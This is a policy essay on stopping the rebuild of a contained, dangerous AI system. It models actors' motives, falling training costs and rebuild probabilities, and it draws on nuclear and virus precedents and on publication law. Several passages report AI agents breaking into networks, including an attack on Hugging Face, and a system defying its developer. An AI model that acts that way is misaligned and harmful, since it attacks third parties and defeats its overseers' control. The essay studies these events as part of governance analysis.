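Few of these actors would describe themselves as amoral. Khan made money from his sales, but he also presented himself as breaking a Western monopoly on nuclear technology, and many Pakistanis considered him a hero. At a conference in Shanghai in 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for open-source AI and for preventing "new historical injustice in AI", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Wider access could help poorer countries, and would also help China compete with American companies. A government that rebuilt a contained system could sincerely make the same argument about injustice.

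Companies can be equally sincere. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely out of concern for safety, and the company has argued that cautious developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. After a catastrophe, a company might reason that someone will rebuild the system anyway and that its own version would be the safest. If several companies reason this way, each company's project gives the others more reason to think a rebuild is inevitable.

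One test of such a claim is whether the developer would let outsiders examine its plan before training starts and would accept their decision if they rejected it. A developer that agrees has given up some advantage for the sake of safety. Declining is weaker evidence, because a sincere developer might fear leaks or think that delay is dangerous. Sincerity may not matter much for prevention, since a developer that wrongly trusts its own safety measures can do as much harm as one that is indifferent to safety.

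### Which pressures work on whom

The table gives a rough judgement of how people with each kind of motive would respond to the same pressure. Most real actors have some of both.

| Pressure | Profit or power | Outrage or conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Fines, lost licences and prison | Strong for companies, weak for states and hidden criminals | Weak, and may create martyrs |
| Making the project unprofitable | Strong for companies and criminals | Weak |
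| Public exposure | Strong if customers or allies leave | Weak, and may attract supporters |
| Proof that the system will not obey its owner | Strong | Weak for those who want it to be free |
| Proof that the system would harm others | Weak | Strong for those who want to help people |
| A fair hearing or supervised preservation | Weak | Some |
| Lack of chips or skilled staff | Strong, though states can pay more | Strong |

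Police used the profit motive against LockBit. The National Crime Agency published its calculation that up to 114 of the 194 affiliates had paid to join and never earned anything. It also publicised cases in which victims had paid and the decryption tool had failed, which gave future victims a reason not to pay. This approach would not deter someone who distributes a banned AI model for free because they think it was wrongly killed.

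An incident can attract people to a system by showing what it can do, and evidence that the system disobeys is probably the best way to counter this. OpenAI gained nothing from its agents' attack on Hugging Face and later locked away the model that did most of it. Even an amoral actor has good reason to avoid a tool that behaves like this, unless it believes it can fix the problem. Investigators could therefore publish in some detail how the system defied its developer, but not how it acquired its skills.

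People who would rebuild the system for moral reasons need different treatment from those who want profit or power. Trusted evidence that the system would have caused more deaths than it prevented may persuade some of them, but it would not persuade a company that expects other people to bear the harm. Threats can backfire with people who have moral motives, as they did in the case of the film industry's encryption key. It would be sensible to combine severe penalties for companies and their executives with a real way for objectors to be heard, because a company that wanted to rebuild the system would benefit from the support of sincere campaigners.

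## How likely it is that someone rebuilds

Nobody can measure the chance that someone rebuilds a contained AI system, but simple models can show what that chance depends on and how much a given precaution would reduce it. One input to these models is how fast training gets cheaper, which researchers have estimated. The other inputs, such as the number of people who would try, are illustrative guesses.

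### When a rebuild becomes affordable

A few companies and states could pay for a frontier training run today. Everyone else has to wait for the cost to fall. Suppose that training the system again costs C today and that an actor can spend B. Better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of a each year, and a dollar buys h times as much computing power as it did the year before. After t years the cost is C/(a·h)^t, which falls to B when

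t = ln(C/B) / ln(a·h)

For illustration, let C be $500 million, B $5 million and h 1.4. Barnett's *The Closing Window* reports estimates of a from 3 to 60. The actor would wait about 3.2 years if a is 3, and about 1.0 year if a is 60.

Raising the actor's budget from $5 million to $50 million would only halve the wait, to 1.6 years if a is 3. Someone who has the weights would not have to wait.

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates h at about 1.49 since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses the prices ordinary buyers paid, and someone buying smuggled chips would probably pay more.

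Estimates of a vary much more. A widely used figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. The paper looks at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025. This rate matters to a rebuilder, who only has to match what someone else has already achieved. But 60 is an average with subjective weights, and the median of the same data is 16. The author expected about 20 for the following year,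 with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence shoddy. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so a single pair of models can distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, it would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement.

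The table uses the same illustrative costs as before, with Epoch's figure of 1.49 for h.

| Yearly improvement in methods (a) | Where the figure comes from | Years until a $500 million run costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No improvement at all | 11.5 |
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 4.2 |
| 3 | Low end of Barnett's range | 3.1 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.7 |
| 20 | MIRI's expectation | 1.4 |
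| 60 | High end of Barnett's range | 1.0 |

A rebuild after a shutdown may take longer than the shortest estimated waits. Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured progress came from better training data, including distillation, which would be harder once the strongest models were shut down. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the original's training compute.

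### What a halt on research would change

With a at 3, the wait is 3.1 years. If all research on better methods stopped, a would fall to 1 and the wait would lengthen to 11.5 years, because only hardware would still be getting cheaper. Freezing hardware prices instead, with a still at 3, would lengthen the wait to only 4.2 years.

In practice, a halt would be incomplete, and its effect depends partly on where past progress came from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If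 that pattern holds, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas actually came from growing budgets, so limiting the size of training runs would also slow progress. Someone with a small budget would also gain less from the same methods. But the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs about 100,000 times larger.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) likewise concludes that if growth in compute halved, growth in the length of tasks AI can complete would halve too. Its model assumes that research cannot speed up without more compute, which the authors acknowledge is open to dispute.

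A limit on compute would still allow plenty of research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements used in two leading open models. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. This estimate counts only published experiments and weights every improvement equally. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A strict limit that blocked half of the improvements might therefore block considerably more than half of the progress.

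If a halt reduced a from 10 to 2, for example, the wait would grow from 1.7 years to 4.2. The wait could shrink instead if AI systems took over the research. Epoch AI's article on software progress gives a roughly 15% chance that automated research would make training 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that rate, the cost of the $500 million run would fall to $5 million in less than five months. A halt would achieve little if it stopped human researchers but left such systems running.

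### The chance that at least one succeeds

Being able to afford a rebuild is not the same as attempting one, and most of those who could would have no wish to. Suppose that N actors could rebuild the system and that each has a chance p of doing so in a given year, which covers both the decision to try and the chance of success. If they act independently, the chance that none succeeds is (1−p)^N, so the chance of at least one rebuild is

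1 − (1−p)^N

With 100 actors and a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one rebuilds the system within a year is 63%. Cutting either number tenfold lowers this to about 10%, but the risk recurs every year, so the cumulative risk would reach 63% after ten years instead of one.

Falling costs also increase N, the number of actors who could attempt a rebuild. If only five actors could afford the training run today, each with a 1% chance of rebuilding the system in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 5%. If the price fell to $5 million and 100 actors could afford it, the yearly risk would be about 63%, even if each actor's chance stayed at 1%.

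Detection reduces p. If the authorities stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the yearly risk with 100 actors would fall from 63% to 39%. They would have to stop 90% to bring the risk down to 10%. Large projects should be easier to catch. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme unnoticed.

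Catching one attempt can also prevent others. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers a similar problem, where any of several AI systems might cause a catastrophe, and calls the formula naive because developers would notice failed attempts and respond. Suppose attempts come one at a time, each has a 50% chance of being caught, and the first one caught leads to a crackdown that ends all the rest. The chance of a rebuild would then be at most 50%, however many actors there were. Without the crackdown, it would approach 100% as attempts continued.

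The formula also assumes that one actor's success is unrelated to another's. In practice, many actors would depend on the same leaked file or the same published method. Suppose nothing leaks in nine years out of ten, and nobody can rebuild the system in those years. In the remaining year there is a leak, and each of 100 actors has a 10% chance. Each actor's average chance is still 1% a year, but the yearly risk of at least one rebuild is 10% instead of 63%. When a leak happens, however, about ten actors succeed at once, which would be much harder to contain than a single rebuild.

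Correlation also changes which measures work. In this example, halving the chance of a leak would halve the risk, but halving the number of actors would hardly reduce it, because the remaining 50 would still be more than enough to exploit a leak.

### Well-meaning mistakes

Some of these actors would rebuild the system because they thought it would do more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that a group of such people will act too often even if each is well-meaning and unbiased. The decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and in a large group that person is likely to be badly wrong.

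In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each person estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a person goes ahead only when their error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^N, which is 58% for five people and 97% for twenty.

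They give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released one or two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

If investigators published enough evidence to halve everyone's error, the chance that one of the five would go ahead would fall from 58% to 11%. This assumes that people trust the evidence and do not all misread it in the same way.

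Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should hold back enough to cancel the bias. One way they suggest is for people to share their information and reasoning before deciding, although this may itself be dangerous if it tells others how to rebuild the system. Another is for each person to demand stronger evidence as the group grows. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 1. If the true value is −1, this would cut the chance that someone goes ahead from about 50% to 9%.

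Alternatively, people could keep their own opinion but leave the decision to the group, by obeying existing laws or holding a majority vote. Someone who cannot consult the others could imagine how the others would vote. In 1974 American biologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until attendees at a conference the following year agreed on guidelines.

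Any vote on rebuilding a contained AI system would first require deciding who could vote. If only those able to rebuild it could vote, this would favour those who had kept their chips and staff and exclude those who had given them up because they thought the system too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem and mention including everyone the decision would affect, but they do not settle who should vote.

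The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the result depends on people acting on their first impression. A more careful person would reason that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably saw a problem. The essay considers 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time. If they all reasoned this way, each person with a favourable impression would act only about 15% of the time. If the action were harmful, at least one of them would still take it about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they followed their impressions. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. However, people who are sure enough of their own judgement to defy a worldwide shutdown may be the least likely to reason this way.

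Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* that society already discourages dissent too much, and that people such as Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, did great good by acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They concede that following their principle might not have improved history overall, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. But they add that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. Hornbein also makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, where people widely understand the potential harms. A system that had already caused a catastrophe would surely fall under that exception.

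Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks institutions usually keep it under control. For instance, a researcher can pass on a risky drug candidate because later trials exist to catch its side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says that future AI combines all three. The curse does not describe people who would rebuild for profit or power, since they are not trying to estimate the common good.

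### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A few people might rebuild a dangerous system because they want the destruction it would cause. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. His main thought experiment is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

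Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing forbidden acts, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but does not claim to have shown that it is true.

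He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Deterrence would not stop them even if they were certain to be caught. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from an easy-to-use technology by only 5% or 10%.

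In the earlier example with 100 actors, halving the number reduced the yearly risk much more, from 63% to 39%, because that example treated p as known. If p is instead equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, halving the number of actors reduces the risk only from 35% to 29%. At the low values there is little risk to remove, and at 10% even 50 actors are almost certain to produce a rebuild. Bostrom's reasoning is similar, but his uncertainty is about how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation.

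Bostrom concludes that the world could be made safe from such technologies in general only through much stronger policing and global governance. His extreme example is everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. If this cost about $140 per person each year, the total would be less than 1% of the world's output. He says he has left out almost all of the downsides. These are serious, since whoever controlled such a system could also use it to crush opposition.

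Ćirković replies in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that repression can enlarge the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees her father beaten to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The concern is reasonable, though a novel is weak evidence for how often this happens. If surveillance halved each hostile person's chance of success but doubled the number of hostile people, the expected number of successes would stay the same.

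Ćirković also thinks the urn makes invention look too random, and would rather map possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones. After a containment, people would already know which technology was dangerous, but a map could still help them find other ways of reaching the same abilities.

At today's prices, rebuilding a frontier system would be closer to Bostrom's case of a few powerful actors with strong incentives to do something destructive than to his easy bomb. He thinks changing the preferences of even a few states could help a great deal in that case. As the cost of training falls, more people could rebuild the system, and persuading the most powerful actors would no longer be enough.

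### What the models leave out

The models use a fixed p, but actors respond to one another. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race in which the winner keeps the prize but everyone suffers if the technology causes a catastrophe. An actor who expects a rival to go ahead gains little safety by holding back. The paper finds a "suicide region" in which rational actors race even though the expected result is a loss, and this region grows as the risk of catastrophe rises. It also concludes that a warning incident would not stop the race.

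*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, a state's best choice depends on the risk of catastrophe and on how far it is ahead of or behind its rival. Above a certain level of risk, a state acting purely in its own interest does best by pausing. The two papers may differ mainly in how much one side's restraint reduces the danger it faces. One state's restraint would remove a large part of the risk if only two states could rebuild the system, but very little if dozens could.

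The probability formula also gives every rebuild the same weight. A small group running a stolen copy on a few chips counts as much as a government with a data centre full of them, although the government could do far more with the system. And p is likely to change over time. It might be low just after a catastrophe, while people are frightened and the authorities are watching closely, then rise as memories fade and inspection budgets shrink. Suspicion that a rival is rebuilding the system could raise it at any time. A government that can show it is not rebuilding gives its rivals less reason to try, which lowers p for all of them.

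## Restricting the knowledge needed

The number of people who could rebuild a contained system depends on how many have both the knowledge and the money to do it. Authorities can't make people forget how to train an AI model, but they can slow the spread of methods that only a few people know. Some skills also fade when nobody uses them.

### Four kinds of knowledge

| Knowledge | Example | Can authorities still restrict it after an incident? |
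|---|---|---|
| That the system is possible | News that AI agents broke into several governments' networks | No |
| Published methods | Research papers, open-source training code | Only new publications |
| Trade secrets | A company's mix of training data, its record of failed experiments | Largely, while few people know them |
| Tacit knowledge | Recognising why a training run has become unstable | Partly, because it fades without practice but moves with the people who have it |

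Merely knowing that a system is possible can persuade a government to pay for a rebuild. After the Second World War, many French officials thought that only a superpower could build an atomic bomb. Britain's test in 1952 undermined that belief, and France committed to building a bomb two years later.

Trade secrets are the most promising knowledge to restrict, although they leak when people change jobs. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The law still protects a former employer's specific secrets, but not the general skills employees gained there.

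An incident report can publish methods that were trade secrets. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released a history of its bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The US government wanted to inform public debate and head off lurid speculation, but the release alarmed the more cautious British government. The Smyth Report left out one of the two bomb designs, but it revealed that the project had made two different bomb materials. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), knowing that both had worked helped the Soviet project, which could safely concentrate on one of them first.

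A report on an AI catastrophe could save a rebuilder money in the same way, by revealing which approach worked, how much compute it took or what the developer tried without success. Most readers would not need these details. People defending networks, for example, need to know which flaws the system exploited and how it behaved. But other developers can't check whether their own training carries the same danger unless someone tells them how the system was trained. Investigators could tell them privately, though they are also the people best able to repeat the training.

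### The case for uninventing the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a technology could partly disappear even if its textbooks survived. They compared weapons design to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from written instructions. If designers stopped work for about two generations and trained no successors, their skills would be lost. A government that later wanted nuclear weapons would have to reinvent much of the technology, even if it had the old diagrams.

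The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the fissile material was available. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by two sociologists, points out that Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

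They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that even the best computer models only approximated a real explosion, and that they relied on judgement developed through years of tests alongside experienced colleagues. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to say this, but the few who supported a ban did not deny that such judgement mattered.

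The third body of evidence came from countries that tried to follow the United States. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. When the project's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people for the design laboratory, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and still took five years. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China, then spent several years mastering it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies but had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled staff.

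A lack of tacit knowledge was not the only cause of these delays. Most of the countries also had to produce their own bomb material, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many other things a country needs, including money, a test site and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

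### Replies to the argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that everyone would still know that the bomb works, and that civilian nuclear power and work on conventional weapons would preserve some of the relevant skills. They also conceded that a crude bomb might need much less skill than the weapons governments have chosen to build.

In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested part of this by asking three young physicists who knew nothing about bomb design to design a credible bomb from unclassified information. They succeeded in under three years, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. That is good evidence against relying on secrecy to protect a design, but the physicists never had to build anything, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with the practical engineering.

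People who study disarmament still disagree about how much knowledge would be lost. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* contrasts the writer Jonathan Schell, who argued that nobody can erase the knowledge from the world, with Christopher Ford, who thought a country could find it "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence. Both could be right, since Schell was writing about whether the bomb could return and Ford about how quickly. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole system, along with its materials, institutions and what the weapons mean to people.

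Unless governments banned all AI training, thousands of engineers would go on training smaller or safer models and keep most of the skills needed to rebuild a dangerous system. Only the know-how specific to very large training runs would lapse, such as how to handle the hardware failures and instability that Meta's engineers faced when they replicated GPT-3. Even that know-how would have to go unused for a long time, because an engineer who stopped work in 2026 might be out of date by 2030 but would still be well qualified to rebuild a system from 2026.

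### Two viruses that scientists brought back

Respected virologists, working openly, have recreated pathogens that were lost or unavailable. The team that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005 did not need prior experience with it, because research on ordinary influenza had continued for decades.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new panel of outside experts, reviewed the research on the 1918 flu virus before publication. It unanimously supported publishing, because other scientists could use the results to prepare for a pandemic. Donald Kennedy, the editor of the journal *Science*, said he would have published even if the board had voted against it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in the New York Times that releasing the virus's genetic sequence was "extremely foolish".

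Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, may no longer exist in nature. David Evans of the University of Alberta led a team that synthesised it with funding from Tonix, an American company that wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans also wanted to settle an argument about whether such a virus could be synthesised. His laboratory sought approval from the relevant authorities, but a World Health Organization committee reported that the researchers thought those authorities may not have fully appreciated what the work meant.

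Two leading journals rejected the horsepox paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Critics replied that a newer, safer smallpox vaccine already existed, and that the team had shown others how they might recreate smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. Evans thought the world had to accept that recreating the virus was possible.

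The WHO committee reported that the work had not required exceptional skill, money or time. That may be true for a laboratory like Evans's, but he had studied this family of viruses for decades, and experts easily forget how much they know. Someone without his experience might have failed with the same instructions.

In both cases, the boards and journals debated the wider danger after the virus existed, when the only choice left was whether to publish. To stop a well-intentioned team from rebuilding an AI system, a panel would have to review the project before it began.

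### Limits on publication and secrecy in companies

Barnett and colleagues list several ways to restrict AI research and rate how ready each one is. They give a high rating to tracking key researchers, and a medium rating to banning particular lines of research, monitoring researchers' computers and protecting companies' algorithmic secrets. A high rating means only that there are no technological hurdles, not that researchers would accept being tracked.

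Limits on publication take little effort to impose but are hard to apply to only part of a paper. In December 2011 the US biosecurity board asked two teams studying bird flu to leave out important details. Officials could not find a practical way to pass those details to the scientists who needed them, and the board reversed its advice in March 2012 after the teams revised their papers.

Withholding research can also reveal which subject is sensitive. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If AI companies suddenly stopped publishing on one subject after an incident, rivals would know which subject to investigate. Holding back papers on a whole area of research would be safer, but it would also withhold more useful work.

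A company can divide a project so that few people know all of it. This offers some protection against theft and against staff who leave, but less against trusted insiders. Fuchs was authorized to work at Los Alamos and passed on its secrets out of political conviction. Dividing a project also makes people less likely to notice dangers that arise from how the parts work together.

Restrictions on capability research would go further by stopping people from developing better methods. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some of these restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months, since algorithmic progress makes training cheaper. But it is hard to decide which research to ban. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI safer, but it also helped make ChatGPT a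 commercial success.

### Interviews and other work

Inspectors could interview researchers regularly about their work, as Barnett suggests. A researcher who has disappeared from public life, or whose account does not match a colleague's, might lead them to a secret project. But a refusal to be interviewed is hard to interpret. In the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, many scientists there would not speak to United Nations inspectors in private. American officials treated this as a sign of hidden weapons, but there were none. Some of the scientists probably refused because they were afraid of their own government.

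Specialists who lose their jobs in a shutdown will also need other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its weapons scientists would sell their skills, so they helped fund a centre in Moscow that paid tens of thousands of them for civilian research. In 2005, Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian scientists, which found that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and that those with Western grants were less willing.

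The programme may have helped, but the danger may also have been smaller than people feared. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* raises the possibility that newer nuclear programmes found their staff elsewhere instead of recruiting unemployed Soviet scientists.

Leading AI researchers would be expensive to retain, since some have received offers worth more than $100 million. The obvious alternative work is in safety and defence, where they could help find surviving copies of the contained system, but this work would keep their most dangerous skills in practice. Work in an unrelated field would let those skills fade, though fewer researchers would want it.

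### Researchers who move and programmes that hide

Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate with tracking. Heavy-handed controls might encourage them to leave. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a communist. The government kept him under partial house arrest for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led its missile development. A travel ban might have kept his skills out of China for longer, but he might have chosen to stay in America if he had been treated fairly.

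A government could also run a secret programme. Barnett notes that countries unwilling to open their military data centres may be equally unwilling to open classified research, so even an honest government would be unable to prove that it has no such programme. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme casts doubt on his suggestion that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers unnoticed. The programme employed tens of thousands of people in violation of a treaty the country had signed in 1972, and Western governments did not understand its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

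A rebuild might need fewer exceptional people than Barnett has in mind, since matching a known system is easier than advancing the frontier. But AI researchers are used to publishing, changing jobs and talking to colleagues abroad, so the absence of several of them would be more noticeable than that of Soviet biologists who had always worked in secret.

### What free-speech law allows

American law makes it hard for the government to stop people from publishing what they know. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland that explained how he thought a hydrogen bomb worked. Morland had no access to secrets and had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March, fearing that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

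The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the lawsuit backfired, because it drew attention to the article and effectively confirmed some of Morland's guesses. It also turned research on bomb design into a cause for civil libertarians, much as the film industry later did with its encryption key. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library because officials had declassified it by mistake.

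In *Bernstein v. United States*, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged export rules that treated encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to publish them. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is a form of speech. Three years later, a panel of appeals judges agreed by two to one that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained that speech. The appeals court then withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did.

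Neither case settled how far the government can restrict publication. The *Progressive* injunction shows that a judge may block publication if the danger seems great enough, while the *Bernstein* rulings suggest that a general licensing system for AI papers and code would face a serious challenge. Model weights might get less protection than source code, because programmers can learn how code works by reading it, but nobody can learn how a model works by reading its trillion weights.

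The government has more freedom to restrict people who agreed to secrecy beforehand. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review. Companies can also make confidentiality a condition of employment, since the constitutional right to free speech limits only the government. Information that a developer already keeps secret is therefore much easier to restrict than ideas that outsiders work out for themselves.

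### The evidence METR could not publish

Secrecy about AI research can prevent outside assessments such as METR's recent one of Anthropic. The company gave METR extensive internal data so that it could estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase.

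According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

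In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and declined to supply the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

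Under the arrangement, METR could still disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had also kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence.

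After a catastrophe, a developer would have stronger reasons to hide things. White described the redacted information as highly commercially sensitive and useful to other developers, so even an honest company would find it hard to separate its own interests from the public's. It would be better if someone else decided what to redact. A second team, perhaps from a government institute with secure facilities, could examine all the evidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusions. That would double the number of people who know the secrets, but the risk seems worth taking when a decision to lift emergency measures depends on those conclusions.

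### AI as a source of expertise

MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that tacit knowledge dies with the people who have it, but an AI system that has learned a skill stores it in its weights, which anyone with access can copy. Iraq could buy machines but not the experience needed to use them, whereas a future rebuilder might be able to download some of the experience they need.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how much of this knowledge AI can already supply. The company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

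The 79% matters for a rebuild because watching over a training run is one of the skills that large developers used to learn from their own mistakes. The 46% is harder to interpret. If a project required ten such tasks in a row, an agent with one attempt at each would complete all ten only about 0.04% of the time. With four independent attempts at each, it would complete all ten about 41% of the time, provided that somebody could tell which attempts had worked. In practice, extra attempts would help less than this because an agent often fails repeatedly for the same reason. A small team that could recognise a bad result might get a great deal of help from such agents, but a team of novices would get much less.

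OpenAI's agents also had advantages that a rebuilder would lack, including the company's code and experienced researchers to choose the tasks. But if open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by as little as they have recently, agents as good as October's could be free to download during 2027.

Developers could instruct their models to refuse work that would accelerate AI research, a measure that Barnett and colleagues consider technically ready. The restriction would inconvenience developers, who increasingly rely on such work, and someone running an open-weight model could remove it. Barnett expects controls on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate research, because a model that does this research well could find better methods without any new training. Interviews and job offers would not affect the model, so authorities would have to control the chips it runs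 on.

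## Restricting the hardware needed

The number of chips needed to bring back a contained system depends on whether someone has to retrain it or can restart a copy. According to Barnett, retraining may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while restarting a copy may take only a few. Hardware controls can therefore do a lot to stop someone who has to retrain the system, but much less to stop someone who kept a copy.

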